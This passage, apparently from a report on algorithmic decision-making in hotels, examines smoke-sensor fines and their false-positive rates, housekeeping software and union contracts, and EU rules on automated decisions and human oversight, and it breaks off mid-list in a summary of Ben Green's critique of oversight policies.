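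Hotels can also charge for smoking without inspecting the room. According to Hospitality Upgrade, a manager may review a list of alerts and decide whom to charge, or the sensor system may add fees to bills automatically through the property management system. Automatic billing leaves the decision to the software. Hotels can program some systems to exempt valuable guests, such as casino high-rollers, but a clerk may not have permission to waive the fee for a family with a baby.

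### Hotels that reversed charges

Couch-Friedman (2026), a consumer advocate who writes for the travel website The Points Guy, describes a dispute at the Kimpton Palladian in Seattle. Joseph Tincher, who has a history of asthma, stayed there with his pregnant girlfriend in September 2025. Two days after they checked out, the hotel charged him $500 because a Rest sensor had flagged cigarette smoke. He offered to take a nicotine test, but the general manager declined and later wrote that the system's vendor had confirmed the detections were valid.

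The hotel offered to refund half, which Tincher refused. He disputed the charge with his card company, but the hotel submitted the sensor's report and won both the dispute and the appeal. Four months after the stay, Couch-Friedman contacted the hotel and reached a new general manager, who saw that nobody had inspected the room after the alert and reversed the charge without asking for medical records. The two managers had the same authority and sensor data, but the second treated the missing inspection as a reason not to charge.

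At The Strat in Las Vegas, Mikel Wilham and his wife were celebrating the end of his chemotherapy when the hotel charged them $396 for smoking. The general manager refused their request to inspect the room immediately and relied on the sensor's printout. They got a refund two months later, after Couch-Friedman saw their medical records and reached the hotel's executives.

In November 2025, the same hotel charged Patrick Brown $566 after his girlfriend spent a long time in the bathroom shaping a mohawk with hair spray, gel, a blow dryer and a flat iron. He also spent two months arguing before Couch-Friedman intervened. The hotel refunded him because nobody had inspected the room and the couple were willing to provide doctors' reports. The Wilhams' refund had evidently not led The Strat to inspect Brown's room before charging him. Jetsetter Guide's *Hidden Hotel Sensors Hit Nonsmokers With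 Bogus Fees* reports that the hotel had raised its standard fee from $350 to $500 plus tax, which is consistent with the two charges.

The Pell, a hotel near Newport, Rhode Island, charged Jessica Sathre a $500 smoking fee when she stayed there for her son's graduation from a navy school. Sathre, a nurse practitioner, offered to be tested for nicotine and marijuana, but the manager would not change his decision, the Boston television station WHDH reported. Months later, in July 2025, the hotel charged the travel journalist Zach Griff the same amount. After he posted a video that went viral, the general manager promised him that he would not have to pay, according to Mouse Print's *Nonsmoking Hotel Guests Charged Erroneous $500 Smoking Fee*. Sathre was promised a refund only after Griff's video had spread.

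These cases cannot show how often sensors are wrong, because guests who feel wrongly accused are the ones who contact journalists, and some people who smoke in their rooms will deny it. A doctor's letter is also imperfect evidence, since a visitor could have smoked in the room. Justin Hasty and his wife had stronger evidence in the form of time-stamped photos taken at a games convention when the sensor in their Philadelphia hotel room reported smoking. Home2 Suites refunded their $300 after Couch-Friedman contacted the hotel.

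Guests can't disprove a smoking charge by showing they were out of the room if the reported time of the alert can change. According to Consumers' Checkbook, a guest at the M Social in New York offered photos showing that she had been out at the time, and management later gave her a second report with a different time.

### The makers' claims

Your Mileage May Vary's *This New Hotel Tech Can Detect Smoking* quotes Rest's claim that its algorithm is "rigorously tested and validated across thousands of rooms and real-world conditions". Wynd, a competitor, claims more than 99 percent accuracy. A hotel can't tell from either claim how many innocent guests the sensor will flag. Hospitality Upgrade concluded in 2024 that there was "no good data" on false positives. One supplier admitted to its columnist that the only way to find the product with the fewest was to put competing sensors in a room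 and try things that might trigger them.

Other companies are more cautious. Minut, which also makes sensors, tells customers that "human verification is still key". A distributor of the HALO sensor acknowledges that steam, perfume and cleaning chemicals can cause false positives, according to View from the Wing's *Some Marriott Hotel Rooms Have Microphones*.

Couch-Friedman suspects that hair products combined with heat trigger the alerts, because guests had used them in nearly all the cases she reviewed. This is a useful lead but not proof, since many guests style their hair without setting off an alert. In its printed report, Rest denies that aerosols can trigger the sensor. The company also told the Phoenix television station ABC15 that alerts are not typically associated with hair dryers or humidifiers (*Phoenix hotel guests fight $500 smoking fees*). A fairly inexpensive controlled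 test would settle the question.

Rest told both journalists that it does not charge guests, that hotels are solely responsible for interpreting its data, and that it encourages them to "exercise discretion". But the report its system prints for the front desk includes the sentence "The data indicates that smoking occurred during this period", which gives a clerk little reason to think discretion is needed.

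### Why half the charges could be wrong

Because few guests smoke in their rooms, a sensor that classifies almost every room correctly can still be wrong about half the guests it flags. For example, if guests smoke on 10 of a hotel's 1,000 occupied room-nights, a sensor that catches 95 percent of the smoking and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other nights would flag about 10 nights with smoking and about 10 without.

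- Correct alerts: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alerts: 0.01 × 990 = 9.9

If the hotel charges a guest after every alert, about 51 percent of the charges are mistaken. In general form, with r for the share of nights with smoking, s for the share of smoking the sensor catches and f for the share of other nights it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are correct is

s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

The error rates in this example are assumptions, but the smoking rate is realistic. Suppliers' estimates given to Hospitality Upgrade ranged from 0.6 to 1 percent of occupied room-nights, and up to 2 percent in some types of hotel. With the same sensor, 64 percent of charges would be wrong if the smoking rate were 0.6 percent, and 34 percent if it were 2 percent.

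The example also shows why "99 percent accuracy" means so little. This sensor is right on 989.6 of 1,000 nights. A broken sensor that never sent an alert would also be 99 percent accurate, because it would be right on the 990 nights without smoking. For 95 percent of its charges to be correct, the hotel would need a sensor that wrongly flags only about one in 2,000 smoke-free nights.

A second alert in the same room adds less evidence of smoking than it seems to, because both alerts may have the same harmless cause. If a guest's hair spray triggers the sensor on Friday, it may well do so again on Saturday. WHDH reported that a Boston hotel charged John Krizan $1,000 because the sensor in his room went off twice.

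### What an inspection changes

Now suppose an employee checks the room soon after each alert, and the hotel charges only if she finds smoke, ash or another clear sign, or if the guest admits smoking. Suppose she finds such evidence in 80 percent of the rooms where someone smoked, and mistakenly thinks she has found it in 5 percent of the others.

| Rule | Smokers charged | Innocent guests charged | Share of charges that are wrong |
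|---|---|---|---|
| Charge after every alert | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| Charge only if an inspection confirms the alert | 7.6 | 0.5 | 6% |

The hotel lets off about two more smokers and spares more than nine innocent guests. In a full hotel with 200 rooms, this takes about four inspections a night. Most front-desk teams can manage that, although a lone night clerk would have to leave reception to inspect the rooms.

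The employee has to judge for herself, but if she has heard that the sensor never makes mistakes, she may smell smoke because she expects to. If she confirmed half of the false alerts, about five innocent guests would be charged. Couch-Friedman writes that nearly every hotel manager she has spoken to thinks the devices don't make mistakes, and the Venetian told its guests that the sensors "were 100% accurate".

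Timing also matters because smoke clears and guests leave. An innocent guest can show an employee the humidifier or hot flat iron that may have set off the sensor if the employee inspects the room within half an hour of the alert, but not if the charge first appears two days after checkout, as it did at the Palladian.

### The limits of smell

Hotels have good reasons to want more evidence than an employee's sense of smell. One supplier estimated that housekeepers detect and report only about one in eight smoking incidents. In *FreshAir Sensor* (O'Toole, 2024), the company's founder describes how security staff at the Hilton Miami Downtown often smelled smoke in the corridors but could not tell which room it came from. Housekeepers found the evidence only after the guest had left. The problem is plausible, although the account is marketing. An employee who guesses which room the smoke came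 from may accuse the wrong guest, and may base the guess on who looks like a smoker.

Vaping is especially hard to confirm because the vapour disperses quickly, so an inspection would miss more of it than the example assumes. Vaping also does less damage than smoking and bothers later guests less, so a hotel loses less by not charging for it.

Smoking in rooms is expensive for hotels. A study that FreshAir gave Hospitality Upgrade estimated the average cost at $1,157 per incident, while hotels recovered an average of $145 in fees. The largest part of the cost was business lost to bad reviews, which is hard to measure and which FreshAir has reason to overestimate because it sells sensors. Other suppliers' estimates were lower but still started at a few hundred dollars. The next guest, who may have asthma, also benefits from a smoke-free room.

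### Who profits from an alert

Suppliers advertise sensors as a source of income as well as a way to prevent damage. According to Your Mileage May Vary's *Hotels Have A Sneaky New Fee* (2025), the website of one supplier, Rest, promised a potential 84-fold increase in smoking-fee revenue and up to $1,200 in extra income per room each year. The company's entry in a hotel association's supplier list, Texas Lodging's *Rest*, invites hotels to turn smoking incidents into "measurable revenue".

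Better detection explains only part of the advertised 84-fold increase. If housekeepers catch one incident in eight, a perfect sensor would multiply the number of cases by eight. The remaining factor of about ten would have to come from charging guests whom hotels used to let off, raising fees, winning more disputes or charging innocent people. The figure does not separate these causes.

Wynd's claim of $2,500 to $5,000 in additional revenue per room per year is harder to explain. At $500 per charge, that would be five to ten charges. A room occupied 250 nights a year would have two or three smoking incidents if guests smoked on 1 percent of those nights, and five if they smoked on 2 percent. The claim may include higher fees or other income, but a hotel that made $5,000 per room from $500 smoking charges alone would almost certainly be charging people who had not smoked.

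The hotel has little incentive to check alerts because it keeps the fee. With a $500 fee, the hotel in the example collects $9,700 per 1,000 room-nights if it charges after every alert, and about $4,050 if it inspects first. A false alert also leaves no smoke to remove, so almost the whole fee is profit. The supplier may also benefit from unchecked charges, since some suppliers accept a percentage of the fees they help collect instead of a fixed price.

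Smoking charges bring in income, but angry guests write reviews and take future stays elsewhere. The Boston hotel that charged Krizan told WHDH it no longer uses the sensors. Brent Hayhurst of Curator, a hotel group that has partnered with a sensor company, said his group did not regard the sensors as "a revenue driver" and wanted staff to follow up on alerts. Hotels could remove much of the temptation to profit from these charges by billing only the documented cost of cleaning, because they would then collect nothing for a room that needs no cleaning.

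### Proving a negative

A guest accused of smoking has to prove that she didn't, and she may already have left the room. Darus and Amanda Turner, the couple at the Venetian, sent urine samples to a laboratory when they got home, and the tests found no nicotine or drugs. The hotel refused to show its evidence to a *New York Times* travel columnist who took up the case. The couple's bank returned the money after three months, according to Mouse Print's *Hotel Charged Our Reader $566 Falsely Claiming They Caught Him Smoking*.

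Couch-Friedman found that guests lost nearly all the card disputes she reviewed in which the hotel submitted a sensor report, but Consumers' Checkbook thinks guests have a good chance of winning. Both see only the cases that reach them. A Holiday Inn in Phoenix charged two women $500 each, and both won their card disputes after months of effort. Another guest of the Boston hotel, who had paid by debit card, had not received a refund when WHDH reported her case.

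Hospitality Upgrade advises hotels to choose a system whose incident reports a card company will find hard to refute, and notes that some reports include a scientific explanation of why the evidence is conclusive. Such explanations help a hotel collect from guests who lie about smoking, but they also make a false alert look conclusive to the bank and the hotel's own manager.

No court appears to have decided whether a sensor alert is enough to justify a charge. Both Phoenix guests complained to Arizona's attorney general, but ABC15 does not report any response. Card companies could do much to change hotels' behaviour by asking for the sensor report and an inspection record that shows who went to the room, when, and what they found.

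## Housekeeping and shifts assigned by software

Hotels also use software that can tell room attendants which room to clean next and decide who works on which day. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to schedule, assign, monitor or evaluate workers. Attendants used to carry a list of rooms on a clipboard and choose the order in which to clean them. Many lost that choice when hotels introduced this software, and some unions have since won it back.

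### How software plans the work

The software starts with the rooms guests are leaving (checkouts) and those where guests are staying another night (stayovers). Each room has a number of credits, which often correspond to minutes of work. HotSOS Housekeeping, an app from the travel technology company Amadeus, also factors in early check-in requests and guests' VIP status, according to Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks*. It then ranks the rooms by urgency.

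People decide how many minutes a room should take. Suppose a hotel has 120 checkouts and 105 stayovers, and allows 35 minutes for a checkout and 20 for a stayover. The day's work comes to 6,300 minutes, which requires 15 attendants if each cleans for 420 minutes. If the labour budget covers only 14, a manager can pay overtime, leave some rooms uncleaned or lower the standard. Cutting the checkout allowance to 31.5 minutes would make the plan fit 14 attendants, but the rooms would need as much cleaning as before. Hotels are trying to save labour. Hospitality Net's *HITEC Day Three Reveals What Hotel CIOs Actually Think* (2026) reports that they cut hours worked per occupied room in the first quarter of 2026.

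The app usually records when an attendant starts and finishes each room. UNITE HERE (2023), a union of almost 300,000 North American hospitality workers, told the US Senate that a full-time housekeeper can generate 5,000 cells of data a month. That is about 16 cells per room for someone who cleans 15 rooms a day, 21 days a month.

Scheduling software can turn the same forecast into shifts. If a group cancels 24 rooms due to check out on Thursday, the hotel needs 840 fewer minutes of cleaning, and the software may drop two attendants from the rota. The decision is critical for the attendants because they lose a day's pay.

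### One attendant's day

Suppose an attendant has eight checkouts and seven stayovers, which add up to 420 minutes. Her paid shift lasts eight hours, including two ten-minute breaks. The morning meeting and loading her trolley take another 20 minutes, so she has 20 minutes to spare.

| Time | What the software does | What it has no data on |
|---|---|---|
| 8:20 am | Lists her 15 rooms, most of them on the sixth floor | Her shoulder has hurt since yesterday |
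| 9:30 am | Moves a ninth-floor checkout to the top because the next guest wants to arrive early | Her trolley is on the sixth floor, and departing guests fill the lifts |
| 9:40 am | Allows 35 minutes for that room | The last guests left glitter in the carpet and food on the walls, so it takes 70 |
| 11:00 am | Sends her back to the sixth floor | She could have cleaned a stayover next door |
| 12:30 pm | Sends her to the eleventh floor for a VIP's room | She has half finished another room |
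| 2:00 pm | Lists three checkouts in a row | She would have put a stayover between them to rest her shoulder |

The dirty room takes 35 extra minutes, and the three trips between floors take eight minutes each, so she loses 59 minutes. Even if she uses her spare time and works through both breaks, she is 19 minutes short, about the time it takes to clean one stayover room. The app records a slow room and an unfinished one but not the reasons, so a supervisor who wants to know them has to ask.

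Luz Nuñez, a housekeeper at a resort near Palm Springs, told Proof News that she has to earn 420 credits a day. She logs her breaks but works through them because she fears missing the quota. "The phone doesn't know how dirty the room is," she said. After Elsa Roldan's hotel on the Las Vegas Strip introduced the app, she sometimes spent 20 minutes travelling through the hotel. But a third housekeeper, who gave her name as Flores, found it useful to have a list of her rooms and a quick way to ask for a bedsheet.

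Attendants can report some of what the software misses, such as a heavily soiled room. This helps only if someone gives them more time or takes another room off their list.

### Workload and injury

UNITE HERE asked more than 100 housekeepers to record their daily assignments. One housekeeper had five rooms on one floor and six on another, and her app's route made her switch floors four times and change wings another three times. Cleaning one floor and then the other would have required only one floor switch. Other housekeepers had most of their checkouts at the start of the day. The union published these examples without an average, so they show that bad routes happen but not how often.

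The heavy trolleys make these routes exhausting. In workshops that Spektor, Fox and colleagues held with unionised room attendants for *Designing for Wellbeing* (2023), one attendant described pushing a 400-pound trolley (about 180 kilograms) across several floors. Changing sheets and scrubbing bathtubs add to the strain, and UNITE HERE says housekeepers have the highest injury rate of any hospitality workers. The union argues that long routes make housekeepers rush, which causes injuries. This is plausible, but neither the union nor the researchers compared injury rates before and after hotels introduced the software.

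Spektor and colleagues spoke to 75 attendants between 2020 and 2022, mostly in group workshops. All were union members, and most were active in changing their workplaces, so they were probably more critical of management and better with the app than the average attendant. Their hotels used the same app, which the researchers call UpKeep, but most hotels did not let attendants choose the order in which they cleaned rooms. The strictest settings showed attendants only one room at a time, which many found stressful.

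Attendants also did work that earned no credits, such as bringing towels to guests who had declined cleaning but asked for them. Late entries by other staff could count against attendants too. One woman said the front desk sometimes entered a request an hour late, so the app showed that she had kept the guest waiting that long.

Some attendants suggested a button for rejecting extra rooms, then changed their minds when the researchers showed them a design. They feared being fired for using it, and one pointed out that someone else would have to do any work she refused.

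### A hotel with its own rules

Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Working Together*, describe a more flexible arrangement at a unionised hotel on the US West Coast. They visited for three days in May 2023 and interviewed 60 people, including 37 room attendants. The attendants clean 14 rooms a day, and their contract lets them choose the order.

The app has no proper setting for letting attendants choose the order in which they clean rooms. The hotel therefore gives every room the same priority, and attendants press "come back later" until they reach the room they want. Supervisors still insist that attendants clean urgent VIP rooms when asked. They also reprimand attendants who clean several rooms before logging them, because the front desk needs to know which rooms are ready.

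A dispatcher, called Dana in the study, assigned extra rooms herself instead of letting the software do it. She knew all 38 attendants on duty by voice and considered their seniority and usual sections. When attendants found "do not disturb" signs, she offered them other rooms while counting their credits in her head. This system depended heavily on one experienced person, and several attendants complained that it was slow or that nobody answered their requests.

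When a room is unusually dirty, a manager or colleague often comes to help the attendant. The managers do not change the credits in the app at the time, so the record does not include this help. One manager said he corrects the credits later when he does his paperwork.

The records also protect workers. A front-office manager described using them when a guest accused staff of losing a suitcase, which later turned up in the guest's car. Spektor and colleagues heard of no case in which this hotel had used the app to discipline anyone, although the reprimands for late logging show that supervisors still care about its records.

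### Who can change an assignment

| Person | What she can change | How the change may count against her |
|---|---|---|
| Attendant at a hotel with a fixed order | Nothing, though she can report a problem | A room she skips appears as incomplete |
| Attendant at the West Coast hotel | The order of her rooms, except urgent ones | Logging several rooms together can earn a reprimand |
| Dispatcher at the West Coast hotel | Who gets an extra room | A slow response leads to complaints from attendants |
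| Manager at the West Coast hotel | Credits, and who helps with a difficult room | Neither study describes a penalty |

These studies report no score for managers who changed assignments, whereas casino-hotels were allegedly scored for overriding prices. Attendants had more to fear from departing from the app than their managers did.

Hotels decide much of this before the shift begins, through the software's settings. A spokesperson for Amadeus told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that each hotel can adapt the company's housekeeping app to its needs. UNITE HERE likewise blames bad routes on how managers set up the software. A hotel that forbids attendants to choose the order in which they clean rooms is therefore at least partly responsible for that restriction.

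*From Rhythms to Stop, Drop and Roll*, a conference paper based on interviews and other qualitative data from housekeeping, finds that the effect on discretion depends partly on when software intervenes in the work. An attendant who gets a list from an app in the morning can plan her day, but she loses that freedom if the app interrupts her every hour with an urgent room, even if she ends up with the same rooms.

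### What managers expect to do

Supervisors also stand to lose discretion. For *Integrating algorithmic management in hotels* (2025), Jianu, Ashton and Lugosi asked 13 British hotel managers and nine academics how such software would change managers' work. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers.

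The first round produced 159 statements, which the researchers condensed into 31. Fifteen experts rated these in the second round. In the third round, 13 reconsidered the six statements on which fewer than 60 percent had agreed. By then, academics outnumbered managers by seven to six. The study is a forecast, so it cannot show which tasks hotels have already handed to software. The table combines the study's examples of current products with its advice to managers.

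| Task | Software's part | Manager's part |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing rooms | Matches rooms to attendants' skills and capacity | Gives fewer rooms to someone with back problems |
| Planning shifts | Draws up the rota and tracks hours | Shortens a shift that staff find unreasonable |
| Assessing work | Records and compares cleaning times | Finds out why someone is struggling and helps her improve |
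| Dealing with staff | Sends instructions | Explains the software's decisions, listens and motivates |

All 15 experts in the second round expected better financial results, and 12 expected managers to become more efficient. But 12 also expected workers and managers to lose autonomy and control, though 11 agreed that managers would keep control unless the software ran automatically. In the final round, 8 of 13 thought managers would have more control but less power to set boundaries, and 10 expected more stress and competition among employees.

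The experts disagreed about the managers' new role. One warned of management from an "algorithmic cockpit", far from the staff. Another firmly believed that managers would have more time to train and help their teams. Jianu and colleagues call the new role "algorithmic coaching": helping staff understand the software and cope with its effects. In a University of Surrey press release, *Are hotel managers becoming obsolete in the age of AI?*, Gould (2025) quotes Jianu's advice that managers must evolve "from controllers to coaches".

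Coaching is a poor substitute for the authority to change an assignment. If the software gives eight checkouts to an attendant with an injured shoulder, she gains little from a sympathetic explanation and needs someone who can take two of them away. The study's advice to intervene visibly and shorten an unreasonable shift is more useful, but managers can follow it only if they have permission and enough staff to cover the missing hours.

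### Favourites and fixed rules

Supervisors can misuse their discretion as well. Suppose a supervisor assigns a friend and another attendant 13 rooms each, which looks fair. By the hotel's standard, the friend's three checkouts and ten stayovers take 305 minutes, while the other attendant's ten checkouts and three stayovers take 410. Software that balances credits would not create this gap, and its records could expose a supervisor who did.

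Credits can also help attendants resist extra work. One woman in the 2023 study checked hers during the day to see how much she still had to do. Another participant suggested that the app stop managers from assigning more checkouts than the union contract allows. The researchers drew up a version that greys out the "assign room" button at that limit, which would reduce a manager's discretion for the attendant's benefit.

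Equal credits mean equal work only if the credits are accurate. If everyone gets 35 minutes per checkout, an attendant who finds glitter in the carpet has more work to do in the same time. A supervisor who knows an attendant is injured may also be treating her fairly by giving her less work than the others. The experts in Jianu's final round were split on whether employees would see software as fairer than managers, with four agreeing, five disagreeing and four undecided.

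Research on how widely hotels use these systems and how they affect attendants' jobs is limited, according to *Algorithmic Management in Hotel Housekeeping*, a Russell Sage Foundation page about a research grant. Amadeus, a supplier, claims in a promotional video that its housekeeping app saves hotels an average of $166 per room a year, or about 45 cents a night, partly because attendants clean more rooms. That figure doesn't measure how the app affects attendants' jobs, and a hotel could achieve some of the saving by making them work harder.

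As a reasonable compromise, software could propose an even division of the rooms and attendants could choose the order in which they clean them. A supervisor on the floor should be able to reassign a room or add credits for a difficult one. The app should record the reason for each change so that others can spot favouritism, and it should not count the change against the attendant.

### Shifts through a staffing app

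Some hotel workers get their shifts from an outside company's app, which may leave them without a hotel supervisor to appeal to. In July 2023, Thomas Bradley arrived for his third shift at the Laguna Cliffs Marriott in California, which he had booked through the staffing app Instawork, and refused to cross a picket line. Labor Notes' *Hotel Workers Strike against Racist Hiring and a Scab App* reports that Instawork retaliated against him. Jacobin's *Southern California Hotel Workers Are on Strike Against Automated Management* (2023) describes this as punishment by algorithmic management. Both publications support the labour movement, and their accounts do not show how often the app penalises workers.

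A staffing app can also give workers more choice. UNITE HERE has worked with Goodwrx, a company whose app matches experienced hospitality workers with temporary shifts at union wages. The union says the app does not force anyone to accept a job. A worker who can decline a shift without losing access to later ones has real discretion over her hours, if she can afford to turn down the pay.

### What unions have won

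UNITE HERE told the Senate in 2023 that contracts covering more than half of its members required employers to negotiate over new technology. Workers won some of these terms only by striking or threatening to strike. Proof News reports that the Culinary Workers Union spent three years negotiating over HotSOS before reaching agreements with major employers on the Las Vegas Strip in late 2022. Roldan can again choose the order in which she cleans her rooms, although the app still times her work.

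Later agreements cover the period before a hotel introduces new software. Bloomberg Government's *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* (2023) describes a Las Vegas union's tentative deal with Caesars Entertainment. The Real Deal's *Hotel union deal puts cleaners on track for $100K salaries* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 workers at more than 250 New York hotels have a new eight-year contract. Hotel Voice's *NYC hotel workers celebrate historic contract victory!* (2026) says that they ratified it on 21 May 2026 and that it adds privacy protections for employees. Under the old contract, employers could introduce technology without the union's agreement. Hotel and Gaming Trades Council's *Enhanced job security*, the union's own summary, says employers have lost that right.

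| Agreement | Terms on technology |
|---|---|
| West Coast hotel, in force by 2023 | Attendants choose the order of their rooms |
| Las Vegas Strip employers, 2022 | Attendants choose the order and mostly stay near their usual rooms, and the app's GPS tracking is off |
| Caesars, Las Vegas, 2023 (tentative) | Six months' notice of new technology, and retraining, severance and continued benefits for affected workers |
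| New York City hotels, 2026 to 2034 | 120 days' notice and bargaining before the hotel introduces new technology or AI |

The right to choose the order in which she cleans rooms helps an attendant every day, for example when her trolley is on another floor. Notice and bargaining help earlier, while the hotel is still deciding how many minutes to allow for a checkout room and who may change the room list. An attendant needs both, because even with full control of the order she cannot fit 450 minutes of work into a 420-minute shift.

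Most American attendants cannot count on such terms, because only about one in ten US workers belongs to a union. Michelle Miller of Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy told Proof News that the result is "a patchwork of protection". Without a union contract, an attendant depends on her manager's goodwill or on the law, such as the EU AI Act's employment rules.

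## Where a human decision is required, and what makes it effective

European law sometimes entitles a guest or employee to a human decision, even where no union contract or company policy does. This right gives them little protection if the person who intervenes cannot recognise a mistake or has no power to correct it.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers hotels in the EU and foreign companies that offer services to people there. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone, with or without profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

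A company may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on contract or consent, it must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Under 2018 guidance from the EU's data protection regulators, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve", because human involvement must be more than a token gesture. Courts can also examine whether the involvement was real. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part. Hotel workers who get their shifts through a staffing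 app could use the same argument.

The SCHUFA judgment extends Article 22 to companies that only supply a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicts whether people will repay their debts by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a woman denied a loan asked the agency for her data. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its clients made the decisions.

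The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that SCHUFA's production of a credit score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Without this ruling, the woman who was refused a loan would have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

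The judgment matters for any company that sells hotels a risk score for each guest. If hotels nearly always turn away guests with a bad score, the seller is probably making decisions under Article 22. The seller has no contract with the guest, so it would probably need her explicit consent or a law that authorises the scoring.

### Three hotel decisions under Article 22

Suppose the young woman who wanted a house in Dallas lives in Lyon instead, and the other two decisions also take place in the EU.

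| Decision | Solely automated? | Legal or similarly significant effect? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses her booking | Yes, unless an agent really considers it | Doubtful for a family visit, likely if she has nowhere safe to sleep | Depends on her situation |
| A sensor alert adds 500 euros to a guest's bill | Yes, if the system bills automatically | Probably, since the hotel claims a debt | Probably |
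| Software raises a room from 200 to 600 euros for everyone | Often | Possibly, but the software has not evaluated any particular guest | Probably not |

The GDPR's examples of a significant effect are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and hiring without human involvement, both of which usually matter more than a weekend rental. A refused booking is still a difficult case because the software cannot identify the guests who have nowhere else to go, so a careful company would offer every rejected guest a human review.

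The sensor measures air, but its reading becomes personal data once the hotel links it to a guest's bill. If a manager reviews the alerts and always charges the guest, the hotel could argue that a person made the decision. The guest could reply that the manager draws strongly on the sensor's label, as the bank did on SCHUFA's score. No court appears to have settled whether the SCHUFA judgment applies to such a case, which differs in that the sensor reports on a room rather than predicting a person's behaviour.

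A price that everyone sees is outside Article 22, even if it leaves a family with nowhere to stay, so protection has to come from emergency price caps. A personalised price is more likely to be covered. The 2018 guidance gives the example of a price so high that it effectively bars someone from a service. An extra 25 euros would hardly meet that standard.

### A proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The governments' negotiators restored that structure in April, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), but their text would make the contract exception easier to use by letting a company rely on it even if a person could have made the decision.

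That would help a hotel that automatically charges guests for smoking. At present, the hotel would struggle to show that automation is necessary, because an employee could inspect the room. Under the April text, that possibility would no longer rule out its argument, although the guest could still demand a human review afterwards.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will start once its members have agreed their own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides adopt a common text.

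### The EU AI Act and hotel staff

The EU AI Act's strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" AI systems. In a hotel, these are mainly systems for hiring and managing people, including software that filters job applications, influences promotion or dismissal, assigns tasks based on someone's behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates performance.

A housekeeping app would probably be high-risk if it compares attendants' cleaning times to evaluate them, but probably not if it only sorts rooms by checkout time. A simple program that adds up credits may not count as AI. The high-risk list does not include room pricing, party screening or smoke sensors. It includes some biometric systems, such as cameras that pick out banned guests in the lobby, but not a face scan that only confirms a guest's identity at check-in.

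The Act divides the duty of oversight between the supplier and the hotel. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The hotel must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must tell employees before it starts using the system on them.

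Of these requirements, the overseer's authority helps a room attendant most. If the app assigns her too many rooms, even a supervisor who fully understands the software cannot help her without the authority to remove some. But the Act does not specify how much time the overseer must have for each case, and a supervisor responsible for 60 attendants may have none.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package described in Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for employment systems now start on 2 December 2027, the date in the compromise covered by Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Rules for AI in certain regulated products follow in August 2028. Until the employment rules start, hotel employees in the EU must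 rely on the GDPR, national labour law and their contracts.

### Who answers for an error

A guest who suffers from a software error may face four companies that can each point to another.

| Company | Its part in the decision | Can the guest hold it responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel owner or operator | Chooses the settings and takes the money | Usually, under the contract or consumer law |
| Brand | Lends its name and may prescribe the software | Less often, because a franchised hotel is a separate business |
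| Booking platform | Shows the offer, screens the guest or collects payment | Depends on its role, as the Los Angeles suit against Airbnb may clarify |
| Software vendor | Builds the system and sometimes runs it | Seldom directly, although the hotel may recover money from it |

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its software tells customers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt used the airline's website to look for flights after his grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the site, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel. He bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

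The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had to take reasonable care to keep the information there accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one page of the site was right and another wrong. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

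The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned false information that a customer relied on. It would help a guest if the hotel's chatbot promised to hold her room until 2 a.m. and the night clerk gave it away at midnight. It would do less for a guest whom software wrongly flagged as a smoker, because she did not rely on any false information. She would argue instead that the hotel had no contractual right to charge her.

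Vendors' contracts often leave the risk with the hotel. The sensor company Rest, for example, says that hotels alone are responsible for interpreting its data. This is acceptable for guests, who need one company that must pay and cannot be expected to find out whose code failed. Because it is harder on the hotel, the hotel should negotiate before signing for access to the system's records and for the vendor to share the cost of errors.

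### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Rules like Article 22 and the AI Act assume that a person can catch a machine's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) disputes that assumption. It examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, of which 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

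His argument has five steps:

1. These policies allow algorithms in serious decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects people only if the overseer can tell good outputs from bad ones.
3. Most research finds that people cannot do this reliably.
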